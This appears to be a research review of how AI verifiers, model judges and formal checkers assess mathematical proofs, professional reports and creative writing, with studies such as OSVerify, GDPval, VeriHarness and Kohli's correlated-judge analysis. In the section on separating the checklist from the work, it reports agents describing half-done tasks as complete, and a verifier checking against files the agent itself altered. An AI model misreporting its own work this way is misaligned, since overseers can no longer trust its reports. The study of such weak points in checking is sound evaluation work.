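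It isn't clear that people will keep doing this digesting themselves. Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra model what one part of the Unique Games proof was meant to achieve, and it assembled the answer from claims scattered throughout the paper. Choosing which questions matter seems harder to hand over to AI, because the choice depends on what mathematicians want to understand.

### Checking proofs written in prose

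Most mathematical papers are still written in ordinary language, as are nearly all arguments in offices. No kernel can check these, so false acceptances build up in long pieces of work. In a run of the AI system Danus that Liu describes, the final proof relied on 499 intermediate facts that an AI verifier had accepted. If 1% of accepted facts were wrong, independently of one another, the chance that all 499 were right would be 0.99^499, or less than 1%. If only 0.1% were wrong, it would be about 61%.

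A stricter verifier would help, but one that is strict about everything would also reject good proofs. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, therefore aim for a verifier that rejects as many wrong proofs as possible while keeping false rejections below a fixed limit, such as 5%. Experts then read the proofs it passes. Accuracy would be a poor target because correct answers to hard problems are so rare that a verifier could score well by rejecting everything.

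Their system, OSVerify, has one part that looks for errors and another that tests them.

1. The first part, the proposer, reads the whole proof, then splits it in two, and usually splits each half again. It looks for errors at every level, with the full proof always in view, and explains how each suspected error could ruin the argument.
2. The second part, the validator, receives one suspected error at a time, together with the problem and the full proof. It classifies the error as not real, minor or substantial, and repeats this 16 times.
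3. Each suspected error gets a score, the share of the 16 verdicts that called it substantial. OSVerify rejects the proof if the highest score reaches a threshold, which its users set to keep false rejections rare.

Suppose a proof divides both sides of an equation by x − 1, and the proposer objects that x might be 1. If the problem states that x is greater than 1, the error isn't real. If the proof omits the case x = 1 but a reader could prove that case in one line, the error is minor. If the theorem fails when x = 1, the error is substantial.

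The design assumes that confirming an error is easier than finding one, as Leike argued about bugs in code. Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with an AI model that judged the whole proof, either once or 16 times. The table shows, for the open model gpt-oss-120b, the percentage of incorrect proofs each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of correct ones.

| Method | Putnam competition problems | Hard2Verify | First Proof research problems |
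|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole proof | 0 | 54.4 | 0 |
| 16 verdicts on the whole proof | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| OSVerify with a specially trained validator | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |

A zero means that the method could stay within the 5% limit only by accepting everything. Raising the number of verdicts on the whole proof from 16 to 64 barely changed the rejection rate on either the Putnam or the First Proof problems, which suggests that the model kept making the same mistakes.

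If 20 of 1,000 attempted proofs were right, then at the First Proof rates experts would have to read 647 proofs after 16-verdict voting, 431 after OSVerify and about 388 with the trained validator, including 19 of the 20 right proofs in each case. This usefully reduces the reading, but passing OSVerify is weak evidence that a proof is right, because 42% of the wrong First Proof solutions passed.

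The 5% limit on false rejections is also imprecise, because the First Proof set has only 35 correct proofs. The limit allows one false rejection, and a second would bring the rate to 5.7%. Nie and colleagues also chose the thresholds using the same proofs they tested on. The Putnam result held up when they set the threshold on 100 other Putnam solutions, with OSVerify rejecting 45 of 58 wrong proofs and 2 of 50 correct ones. The researchers used weak models to imitate problems beyond a model's ability, so stronger models may well do better.

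### OSVerify on research papers

Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its field. It found a mathematical mistake in every preprint, and experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions still held after revision. OSVerify also found mistakes in papers that leading journals had already published or were considering, and some authors revised their work.

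A proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years, offers the clearest comparison between OSVerify and ordinary AI review. Twelve rounds of review by leading models found nothing wrong with an early draft. Liu, who helped develop OSVerify, reports that OSVerify found a mistake using an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and suggested fixes for the three places affected. This suggests that the way OSVerify divides up the work matters as well as the model's ability. But these are selected successes, and Nie and colleagues don't report how many false alarms the research reviews produced.

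OSVerify can also guide the search for a proof. Nie and colleagues paired it with an AI problem-solver, which kept trying until OSVerify passed its work. The two systems proved three open conjectures in relative Langlands duality, a theory that links several areas of mathematics. Experts confirmed the proofs, and nobody used a formal proof checker. Liu says reviewing a paper takes one to five hours and uses less than a tenth of the weekly allowance on a professional AI subscription.

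### Verified checkers that AI agents built

Formal proof can also reduce the need to read AI-written code. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026), a researcher at a German security company describes a project in which AI agents wrote all the code and proofs. A person decided what to build and reviewed only the specifications. The agents built checkers for solvers. Solvers search for a combination of choices that meets a set of rules, and security analysts use them to find out, for example, whether an attacker has any route into a system.

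A claim that no route exists, or that a sudoku has no solution, is hard to check, but some solvers can record their reasoning as a certificate. For example, suppose two yes-or-no choices, x and y, must satisfy four rules: "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y", and "not x or not y". The certificate shows that x must be true, because if it were false, the first rule would require y to be true and the second would require it to be false. With x true, the third and fourth rules conflict over y in the same way, so no combination works. A checker only has to confirm each step. Certificates for real problems can be very long, and the largest in Philipp's tests was 4.6 gigabytes.

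The agents wrote about 87,000 lines of Rust code for the fast checkers and 45,000 lines for Isabelle, another proof checker. The checkers confirmed all 3,726 solver answers in the main test. The work also uncovered defects in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. One checker read the number 010 as 8, following an old programming convention, and so accepted a false proof. One solver ignored commands to discard part of the input, so it gave a valid proof for a different problem from the one the user had asked about.

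Philipp concludes that the specifications "matter most, and no tool can check them". One specification, which described the meaning of a language between a program and the solver, failed four of its six reviews, although the agents' own validation program had reported complete success every time. Even published standards contained mistakes, including a misplaced bracket in a definition.

Those four failures were found by AI agents working separately from the ones that wrote the specification. AI can therefore find contradictions and loopholes in a specification, though Philipp warns that reviewers using the same family of models may share blind spots. AI has more trouble noticing a requirement that nobody wrote down. For example, the checkers' specifications guarantee that any answer the checker accepts is right, but a checker that rejected everything would also meet that guarantee. Whoever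 approves the specification has to notice that it doesn't require the checker to accept correct answers.

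## Reports, spreadsheets and freelance projects: AI that grades professional work

Before a report or spreadsheet goes to a client, someone has to read it, trace its figures to their sources and judge whether it answers the request. No proof checker can make that judgment for them. Researchers who test AI on professional work have the same problem as a manager, but with thousands of documents. They increasingly use model judges, which are AI language models that grade or compare pieces of work. The performance of these judges is some of the most direct evidence on whether AI can check office work.

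### Blind comparisons by professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including legal, nursing and engineering work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation read the request and its reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled versions of the finished work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human version in 47.6% of comparisons. The experts may sometimes have guessed which version came from AI, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

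Two experts who compared the same work agreed 71% of the time. OpenAI trained an AI grader to make the same comparisons, and it agreed with the experts 66% of the time. These rates measure agreement, so they don't show that the grader is almost as accurate as an expert.

Suppose that every comparison has one right answer, with no ties, and that graders make mistakes independently. Two experts who are each right 82.4% of the time will both be right in 68% of cases and both be wrong in 3%, so they will agree in 71%. An AI grader that agrees with such experts 66% of the time, five points less often than they agree with each other, is right about 75% of the time, which is about eight points less often than they are.

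The real gap could be larger or smaller, because graders don't make mistakes independently. If experts tend to overrate good-looking slides, they will agree with each other more often without being right more often, and an AI grader with the same bias will agree with them too. Appearance did matter in these comparisons. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly.

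A ranking also doesn't show whether the work is usable. When other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred GPT-5's version in 23% of their ratings. In about 29% they rated it bad or catastrophic, and in most of the rest they rated it acceptable but weaker than the human version. A manager has to judge whether work is usable, usually without a colleague's version to compare it with.

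### What a human check costs

GDPval also provides one of the few estimates of the time and money needed to check professional work. Doing a task took an expert 404 minutes on average, worth $361 at typical wages. Reviewing an AI version took 109 minutes, worth $86. If the expert tries AI once and does the task by hand when the result isn't good enough, the expected total time, as in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, is the AI's time plus the review time, plus the time by hand multiplied by the chance of having to redo the work. Patwardhan and colleagues used the share of comparisons that a model won as the chance that its work was good enough. GPT-5 won 39%, which gives about 360 minutes, 11% less than doing the task by hand. GPT-4o won 12.5%, which gives about 464 minutes, an hour more than doing it by hand. AI starts to save time at a win rate of about 28%.

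As AI improves, review takes up a larger share of the remaining time. At a win rate of 80%, the total would fall to about 194 minutes, of which 109 would be review. The calculation assumes that the reviewer never accepts bad work, and it leaves out the damage from catastrophic mistakes.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI on real freelance projects that clients paid for. Human evaluators compare the AI's files with the ones the freelancer delivered and decide whether the AI's are at least as good. Mazeika and colleagues used human evaluators because they considered the projects, which include games, animations, product designs and architectural drawings, too complex and varied to grade automatically. A grader may have to play a game or rotate a 3D model to find its flaws.

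The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is rapid progress in producing work, but it makes checking more important. A client would have no reason to use an agent that succeeds 2.5% of the time. If the client commissions 100 such projects from an agent with a 41.3% success rate, about 41 will be as good as a professional's and about 59 won't, and the client has to tell them apart without a freelancer's version for comparison.

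### Grading with a rubric

A rubric is a written list of criteria that replaces one broad judgement with many narrow ones. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 130 tasks that professionals in healthcare and finance created. The requests are as short as a message from a colleague, and the agent has to work out which of about 20 files matter. Each task's rubric typically has around 50 yes-or-no criteria.

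One of the finance tasks is itself a supervisor's check. A colleague asks whether anything should stop the first reports on a new client's fund from going out that day. One of the 13 files is a screenshot of a share price in South African cents. Somebody typed the price into the system as rand, which are worth 100 times as much, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears as $26 million. The rubric requires the agent to find this mistake, put the overstatement at about $25.7 million and recommend holding the reports until someone corrects the price. The agent also fails if it objects to another share price that looks odd but is right.

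The grading has four steps.

1. When the agent has finished, a model judge (Claude Opus 4.8) receives the request, the criteria and the names of the input files.
2. The judge opens the finished files and recomputes values instead of trusting the agent's formulas. It doesn't accept the agent's own description of a file as evidence.
3. For each criterion, it gives a yes or no and cites the evidence.
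4. The attempt passes only if it meets every criterion.

Claude Opus 5.5 passed the most attempts, 24.7% in healthcare and 23.9% in finance. The median model passed 0.6% and 2.5%, respectively. If meeting 90% of the criteria were enough to pass, Opus 5.5 would pass about 60% of attempts in both fields. But because all criteria count equally, an attempt could then pass even if it missed the decisive one.

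Several of the published failures happened because the model didn't verify its inputs. In the fund task, GPT-5.6 Sol found two smaller pricing mistakes and recommended holding the reports, but left the $25.7 million overstatement in place. Qwen 3.8 Max was asked to compare the cost of printing checks in-house with the cost of outsourcing. It counted electronic payments as printed checks, so it used 2,838 for a year in which the company printed 138, and it recommended the more expensive option.

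Finley and colleagues don't report how often their judge agrees with professionals, so we can't compare it with GDPval's 66%. Even a low error rate would matter, because an attempt has to meet every criterion to pass. If the judge wrongly failed 1% of the criteria that an attempt had met, a perfect attempt at a task with 57 criteria would pass only 56% of the time (0.99^57). The published costs, about $7 to $11 per attempt for Opus 5.5, exclude the judge, which may take up to an hour and a half to grade an attempt against 60 criteria.

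The larger difficulty for a company is that someone who already knew about the cents had to write the rubric. Checking whether a memo mentions them is much easier than noticing them. For recurring work, such as monthly fund reports, a company could write a general criterion once, for example that every price's currency unit must match its source. For a one-off decision, writing the rubric may take most of the effort of checking.

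### Comparing attempts and combining weak verifiers

A model judge can compare several attempts at the same task without a rubric. In a pairwise tournament, the judge reads the request and two attempts, picks the better one, and then compares the winner with another attempt until one remains. No one has to define an absolute standard, but the winner may still be wrong, and the judge must read two whole pieces of work for every comparison. Model judges can also favour an answer because of its position. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges and found that all of them leaned towards the answer labelled A, although their instructions warned against this and the order was random.

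The generation-verification gap is the difference between how often at least one attempt is right and how often the judge picks a right one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) presents Weaver, a system that narrows the gap by combining many weak verifiers.

1. An AI model writes 100 answers to each question.
2. Up to 33 verifiers score every answer. Some are model judges, and others are reward models, which are trained to give answers a score.
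3. Weaver turns the scores into yes-or-no votes and discards the least informative verifiers.
4. It estimates how accurate each remaining verifier is, mostly from how often the verifiers agree with one another.
5. It gives more weight to the accurate ones and picks the answer most likely to be right.

A small example shows how the fourth step can work without an answer key. Suppose that half of all answers are right, and that verifiers A, B and C each do better than chance and make mistakes independently. A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. If each verifier is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, the only accuracies that fit these figures are 90% for A, 80% for B and 60% for C. Now suppose A accepts an answer and the other two reject it. The odds that it is right are (0.9/0.1) × (0.2/0.8) × (0.4/0.6) = 1.5, or a 60% chance, although a majority vote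 would have rejected it. Weaver uses correct labels for about 1% of the questions to estimate how common right answers are.

On four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, Weaver picked a right answer 87.7% of the time. Choosing the most common answer worked 72.2% of the time, and a perfect verifier would have reached 91.9%. Running dozens of large verifiers on 100 answers takes a lot of computing, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained one small model to imitate the verifiers' combined verdict. The small model kept about 98% of the accuracy and cut the computing needed for verification by up to 99.97%.

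Weaver works poorly on very hard problems, where few of the 100 answers are right. Its estimates also depend on the verifiers making separate mistakes. If A and B made the same mistakes, they would agree more often, which would lead Weaver to overestimate their accuracy. The questions also have short answers that are either right or wrong, whereas a report can contain a hundred claims, some right and some wrong.

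### Agents that test claims against the source files

A careful reviewer reads a report and also opens the files behind it. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), built at Google and Cambridge, has an AI model check its own work this way. The model makes ten attempts at a task, then checks them without a rubric or a reference answer.

Suppose the task is to report a company's revenue for 2025. Some attempts take 100 million from a draft report and others take 120 million from the final one, but all give the figure in dollars.

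1. One copy of the model looks for claims on which the attempts differ and finds evidence to settle them. It checks the version history and confirms that the final report replaced the draft, so 120 million is right.
2. A second copy looks for mistakes that all the attempts share, including requirements that all of them overlooked. It checks the source and finds that the company reports in euros.
3. A third copy reads both sets of findings, picks the best attempt and lists the corrections it needs.
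4. The model makes the corrections and attaches a record of the evidence.

Zhang and colleagues compared VeriHarness with other methods on five sets of professional tasks, covering banking, law, consulting, spreadsheets and code. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote among ten attempts | 47.5 | 50.4 |
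| Pairwise tournament | 49.1 | 51.3 |
| Agent that can open the files, without VeriHarness's steps | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, choosing an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, choosing and correcting | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Perfect choice among the ten | 62.7 | 63.1 |

Access to the files provided only about half of VeriHarness's gain from choosing among attempts, so what the model checks for also matters. Choosing with VeriHarness still closed less than a third of the gap between making a single attempt and always picking the best of several.

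Choosing an attempt cost $1.44 per task with Gemini and $3.92 with Claude, about a quarter of the tournament's cost with Claude. Choosing and correcting together cost about three times as much as choosing alone. Producing the attempts cost more, at over $100,000 for about 26,000, or roughly $40 for each set of ten.

VeriHarness helped mostly where Claude's ten attempts disagreed. On the banking, law and consulting tasks, its choice scored 6.1 points above the average attempt in those cases, but only 0.6 points above it where the attempts gave the same answer. Even when all ten attempts shared a value, it was wrong 34% of the time. In about 70% of the shared mistakes that survived the check, the model confirmed a correct intermediate figure but stopped checking where the original attempts had stopped, and the mistake came in a later step.

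VeriHarness can improve by learning from its failures. The model reads the grader's comments on practice tasks and writes itself instructions, such as to check that a growth rate uses the years in its label. In two separate runs, it learned not to accept an answer as correct just because a recalculation matched the other attempts. On new tasks, instructions it developed from scratch raised scores by 11.0 points on one benchmark and 5.7 on another. A company would have to supply the graded examples needed for this learning.

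Model judges also graded much of the work in this comparison, so some of the gain could reflect what those models tend to score highly. The spreadsheet benchmark avoids that problem because a program compares each cell with a reference workbook. VeriHarness gained 4.9 points on that benchmark with Gemini and 4.2 with Claude, so AI grading doesn't explain all of the improvement.

### Keeping the checklist separate from the work

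An agent that has done only half a task may describe the task as if that half were the whole. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by dividing the check among several AI roles. One breaks the agent's account of its work into separate claims. Another lists the requirements of the original task without seeing the agent's account or results. A critic looks for gaps in that list and for conditions that would fail correct work. Other roles then propose a test for each requirement, run it and review the evidence. An ordinary program combines the results into a verdict on a scale from "verified" to "refuted", and it never counts a crashed test as a pass.

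Sun and colleagues tried this on 89 computer tasks, with five recorded attempts at each. Only 36 tasks had both successful and failed attempts, so the choice mattered only for those. Agent-as-a-Verifier ranked a successful attempt first on 30 of the 36, compared with 24 for a method in which the same AI model only read and scored the records. The scores from reading were hard to tell apart, with 139 of 180 between 0.45 and 0.55. The comparison is somewhat favorable to Agent-as-a-Verifier, because it got credit whenever a successful attempt tied for first place.

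The six misses had three causes. In two, the verifier accepted a failed attempt because it tested the result against files the agent had changed. In another two, it read one phrase of the task too literally and rejected the only successful attempt. In the last two, it couldn't run the decisive test. A company would have similar problems if it checked an invoice against a ledger that the same agent had updated, or rejected a good report for being a page too long.

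The verifier can also send the agent counterexamples while the agent is still working. With this feedback, the agent completed 73 of 87 computer tasks instead of 63, but took about ten times as long. That delay may be acceptable for an annual budget, but not for a customer waiting on the phone.

### Verifiers that accepted every altered file

AI verifiers can also fail completely on defects that a simple rule would catch. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) studies AI agents that reconfigure computer networks. Before the system marks a change as complete, it collects readings from the routers, and an AI verifier decides whether they are sufficient evidence.

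The researchers took six sound dossiers and made four copies of each, adding one visible defect to each copy: an outdated reading, output from a command nobody had asked for, a reading that a later one contradicted, or a summary presented as raw data. Two verifiers, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, accepted all six sound dossiers and all 24 altered ones. They judged every dossier three times and gave the same verdict each time, so consistent verdicts are not evidence of accuracy.

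A simple rule-based program accepted the six sound dossiers and rejected all 24 altered ones. The comparison favors the program, because the researchers wrote its rules for exactly these four defects and both verifiers were small models. The program would miss a fifth kind of defect. Still, if a company knows that people sometimes attach last year's price list, it should have a program compare the dates rather than rely on a model judge to detect the error.

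### Why checking gets harder as producers improve

A verifier that works well on today's output may work badly on next year's, because better producers make subtler mistakes. Suppose an AI model writes 100 reports, 50 of them right, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right reports and 30% of the wrong ones. The verifier accepts 45 right reports and 15 wrong ones, so 75% of the accepted reports are right.

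Then a better model writes 100 reports, of which 80 are right. The remaining mistakes are harder to spot, and the verifier now accepts 60% of the wrong reports. It accepts 72 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so about 86% of accepted reports are right. The check used to raise the share of right reports by 25 points and now raises it by 6. Some of that decline is inevitable because there are fewer mistakes to remove. But if the verifier still accepted only 30% of wrong reports, 92% of the accepted ones would be right.

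Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Variation in Verification*. They had 15 AI models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each model judge answers from all 15. To keep the comparison fair, they measured how well verifiers caught mistakes using only questions that every model had got wrong at least once.

The decline was larger than in the example. In mathematics, one verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. If a producer whose mistakes were caught only 17% of the time were right 80% of the time, and the verifier accepted 95% of its right answers, the share of right answers would rise only from 80% before the check to about 82% among the accepted answers.

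Weak models often contradicted themselves, which revealed their mistakes. Stronger models tended to make a mistake early, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Finance managers know this kind of mistake from budgets that add up but start from an outdated payroll figure.

On answers from strong producers, using GPT-4o as the verifier gave little more benefit than using a much smaller model. Verifiers also rejected more correct answers when the questions were hard. They tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results, and in 39% of the false rejections on hard questions, their own solution contained a mistake.

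The models in this experiment are old by current standards, and they judged by reading, without opening files or running programs. Companies can also upgrade the verifier whenever they upgrade the producer, so the decline is a warning about leaving a verifier unchanged rather than proof that checking must fall behind. Still, the 17% shows that a company that switches to a better producer can't rely on the verifier error rate it measured before the switch.

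### Nine judges worth two votes

Companies could try to make up for weak verifiers by using several, but model judges tend to make the same mistakes. If nine judges were each right two times out of three and made mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right about 86% of the time. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites a finding by Kohli, a researcher at Apple, that nine model judges can be worth about two independent votes.

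Kohli gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The ground truth was the most common answer among 100 people. Kohli then calculated how strongly the judges' mistakes coincided and applied a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

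Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their mistakes. Nine judges count as nine independent votes if φ is 0 and as one if φ is 1. Kohli measured φ at 0.391, so nine judges count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as fewer than 2.6 votes.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as its best member, at 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same strengths and weaknesses would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, but a company can identify the best judge only if it has correct answers to check the judges against.

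All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. A manager might reasonably skip the human check after seeing nine approvals, but would then accept about one mistake in every eleven items.

Choosing judges from different companies helped little. In each of the three pairs of models with the most similar mistakes, the two models came from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most alike. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their mistakes more similar. Giving more weight to accurate judges closed at most 11% of the gap between these judges and judges who vote independently.

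Weighting made little difference for Kohli's judges because they were all about equally good, with error rates between 28% and 36%. Weaver's verifiers, by contrast, ranged from good to poor, and much of its gain came from relying less on the poor ones. Weaver's task is also easier in one respect, because it needs to find only one right answer among 100 and can still succeed if it misjudges many of the others.

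Some of the shared mistakes in Kohli's test may not be mistakes. When 55 people out of 100 call a sentence neutral and 45 call it a contradiction, a model that answers "contradiction" is marked wrong. But ambiguity explains only part of the result. On 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. In a separate test of choosing the better of two answers, where the right choice was known, they were worth 1.99. The tests don't cover long reports, and the models are at least a year old, but VeriHarness's finding that a third of unanimous values were wrong also suggests that models share mistakes.

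To measure how reliable AI reviewers are, Gusev and Bernal Neira recommend that experts check a random sample of the work they have accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the audit whenever the models change. If 9% of accepted reports were wrong, a sample of 50 would contain four or five wrong ones on average, and the chance of it containing none would be less than 1%. At GDPval's 109 minutes per review, checking 50 reports would take experts about 91 hours.

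## Writing, design and music: judging creative work

Someone who checks a client report can trace its figures to a source, but there is no source to check a short story's quality against. Creative work also covers several jobs. When a small publisher brings out a cookbook for people who work nights, for example, somebody decides that the book is worth making, a writer and an illustrator produce the pages, and an editor and an art director choose between drafts and covers.

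AI now does much of the production. It can do some of the choosing if someone specifies what to look for, but it has chosen poorly without such guidance. It can also suggest what to make, though its suggestions tend to be similar.

### AI prose in blind comparisons

Some of the evidence that AI can write literary prose comes from an experiment with trained writers. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers with a master of fine arts degree (MFA) and three AI models for passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers compared the human passages with the AI ones, without knowing which was which. At first the models had only instructions and examples. Later the researchers trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of each of 30 authors.

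| Share of comparisons that AI won | Instructions only | Trained on the author's works |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, MFA readers | about 27% | 58% |
| Writing quality, general readers | about 57% | 70% |
| Match to the author's style, MFA readers | about 29% | 74% |
| Match to the author's style, general readers | about 51% | 80% |

The percentages in the first column come from odds ratios reported in the study. The extra training made the prose less clichéd, and the MFA readers went from usually rejecting AI passages to slightly preferring them. Training a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, about 0.3% of what the human writers would charge for a manuscript of that length. That figure excludes the labor of turning raw text into a publishable novel. A 450-word passage doesn't test whether AI can sustain a plot, and because the writers and models received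 detailed instructions about content, the experiment provides little evidence about their ability to decide what to write.

The models date from 2024, so AI can probably write better now. AI has also improved quickly at visual work, judging by the Remote Labor Index, which includes many freelance design projects.

### Why there is no answer key

Researchers often measure agreement between judges with a statistic called kappa:

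κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is how often two judges agree and p_e is how often they would agree by luck. In the first round of the prose experiment, kappa for writing quality was 0.41 among MFA readers and 0.08 among general readers. If luck alone produces agreement half the time, two MFA readers chose the same passage about 70% of the time, and two general readers about 54%.

Seventy percent is close to the 71% agreement among GDPval's professionals, so experts may not disagree much more about prose than about reports and spreadsheets. But an invoice can often show which of two accountants is right about a figure, whereas neither reader has made a mistake when an MFA reader and a general reader disagree about a passage. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) finds that a group made up mostly of experts gives more weight to themes, expressive style and the emotional course of a story.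 A publisher therefore has to decide whose taste matters before a person or an AI can check a manuscript against it.

Audiences also respond late. A book may take years to find readers, long after an editor has accepted or rejected it. Novelty makes early judgment even harder because it depends on what others publish. A cover that looks fresh in January may look tired in June if 50 other publishers have used the same idea.

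Listeners care about authorship, too. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) describes a poll of 9,000 people in eight countries for the music-streaming service Deezer. In the poll, 54% said it would be unacceptable for their favorite artist to create a full track with little human involvement, while 45% would accept the artist using AI to produce, mix or master one. Yet in a 2025 blind test with two AI songs and one human song, 97% couldn't tell which were which. If listeners had guessed at random on each song, about one in eight would have got all three right, rather than 3%, so they may have tended to take AI songs for human ones.

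Authorship is a matter of fact, so it is one of the few things about a creative work that software can test, though the tests can fail. In the prose experiment, a detector called Pangram recognised 97% of the passages that AI models wrote from instructions, but only 3% of those written by models trained on an author's works.

### Model judges that prefer AI writing

An AI model that judged writing as experts do could take over part of an editor's job. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) tested whether models can do this, using 4,729 pairs of texts for which people had already chosen the better one. Experts had judged 2,770 of the pairs and online users the rest. GPT-4o and two reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, did little better than chance. They did especially badly when a person had written one text and AI the other. In one example, a model preferred an AI passage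 to one by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux and praised the AI passage for its emotional depth.

Training helped a good deal. Professional writers had edited 1,282 AI-written paragraphs, and the researchers used 1,000 of these before-and-after pairs to train a model to prefer the edited version. It then chose correctly on 74% of the benchmark. The researchers also had it rate revised drafts of fiction, nonfiction and marketing copy. Nine experienced writers agreed with its preference 66% of the time, and 72% when its ratings differed by more than one point on its ten-point scale.

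A model trained this way may learn what editors cut from AI prose without learning what makes a piece good. It is also limited as a detector of bad AI prose. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) compared the model's scores with people's judgments of whether texts were "slop" and found correlations of only 0.25 for news articles and 0.15 for a second collection.

A more recent test also found a bias towards AI writing. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 441 ratings of 200 short stories from 115 people, many of them ordinary readers. Users of a Reddit forum wrote half of the stories and five AI models wrote the other half. People rated the human and AI stories about equally for creativity, at 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5. The model judge, Llama 3.3 70B, gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every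 AI story a 5. An editor who used it to shortlist stories with perfect marks would keep all 100 AI stories and could not use the scores to choose among them.

The judge wasn't much better at ranking the human stories. Its rank correlation with readers was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.23 means the judge ordered about 62 of every 100 pairs of stories the same way readers did.

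Some of this mismatch may be due to the readers. Each story had only about two ratings, so another group of readers might have ranked the stories differently. Most of the readers were native Italian speakers, and the Italian versions of the human stories were AI translations, which could have made human and AI prose seem more alike.

Model judges do better with narrower questions. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which the scores of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 had almost no correlation with experts' judgments of stories. The kappa for agreement among the experts was 0.41. In another experiment, which asked about five aspects of psychological depth, people agreed more with one another, and the models' correlation with them averaged 0.51 and reached 0.68 for empathy. *Improving Diversity in LLM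 Short Story Generation* (2026) reports still closer agreement on defined criteria, including genre, tone and style. On 100 samples, the model judge agreed with people 89.9% of the time, and people agreed with one another 91.6% of the time. As with the rubrics for office work, though, somebody has to decide which criteria matter, because a story can have the right genre and tone and still be dull.

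The evidence on design is thinner. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, asked three experts to pick the better item in 250 pairs of visual designs, branding, book material and technical work. Five AI models agreed with the experts on roughly 84% to 91% of the visual pairs and on every pair in the other categories. The experts were also unanimous in those other categories, so those pairs were probably too easy. Wu and colleagues, who work at a company called Chance AI, report other flaws in their pilot. The better item came first in 95.6% of the pairs, so they shuffled the order before testing the models, and a word in the file names gave away the answer 91.2% of the time. An art director also seldom has to choose between a good cover and a bad one, and the pilot didn't test the harder choice between five competent ones.

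Clicks give advertisers a quick, objective measure, but Wu and colleagues warn that outrage and platform promotion also drive clicks. An AI model that predicts clicks well might therefore help a sales department but still judge design poorly.

Most of these judges are old by the standards of late 2026, so the results don't show how well the current leading models would do. But a model that writes fluently can still lack good judgment, since GPT-4o wrote passages that general readers liked and was a poor judge of other people's writing.

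### Three times as many books

AI has made books quicker to write, but readers have no more time to read them. New English-language titles in Amazon's e-book store rose from about 100,000 a month in early 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025, according to Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*. They ran an AI detector on previews of about 48,000 books and found AI text in almost none of those from before 2023, 45% of those from 2024 and more than 60% by late 2025.

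Books with AI text attract far fewer readers. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that a book with AI text will collect 61% fewer ratings in its first six years than a human-written book from the same category and month. Many of these books had been on sale for less than a year, so the researchers projected their ratings from how quickly books of different ages gained ratings over two months in 2026. Human-written books also have better sales ranks and star ratings.

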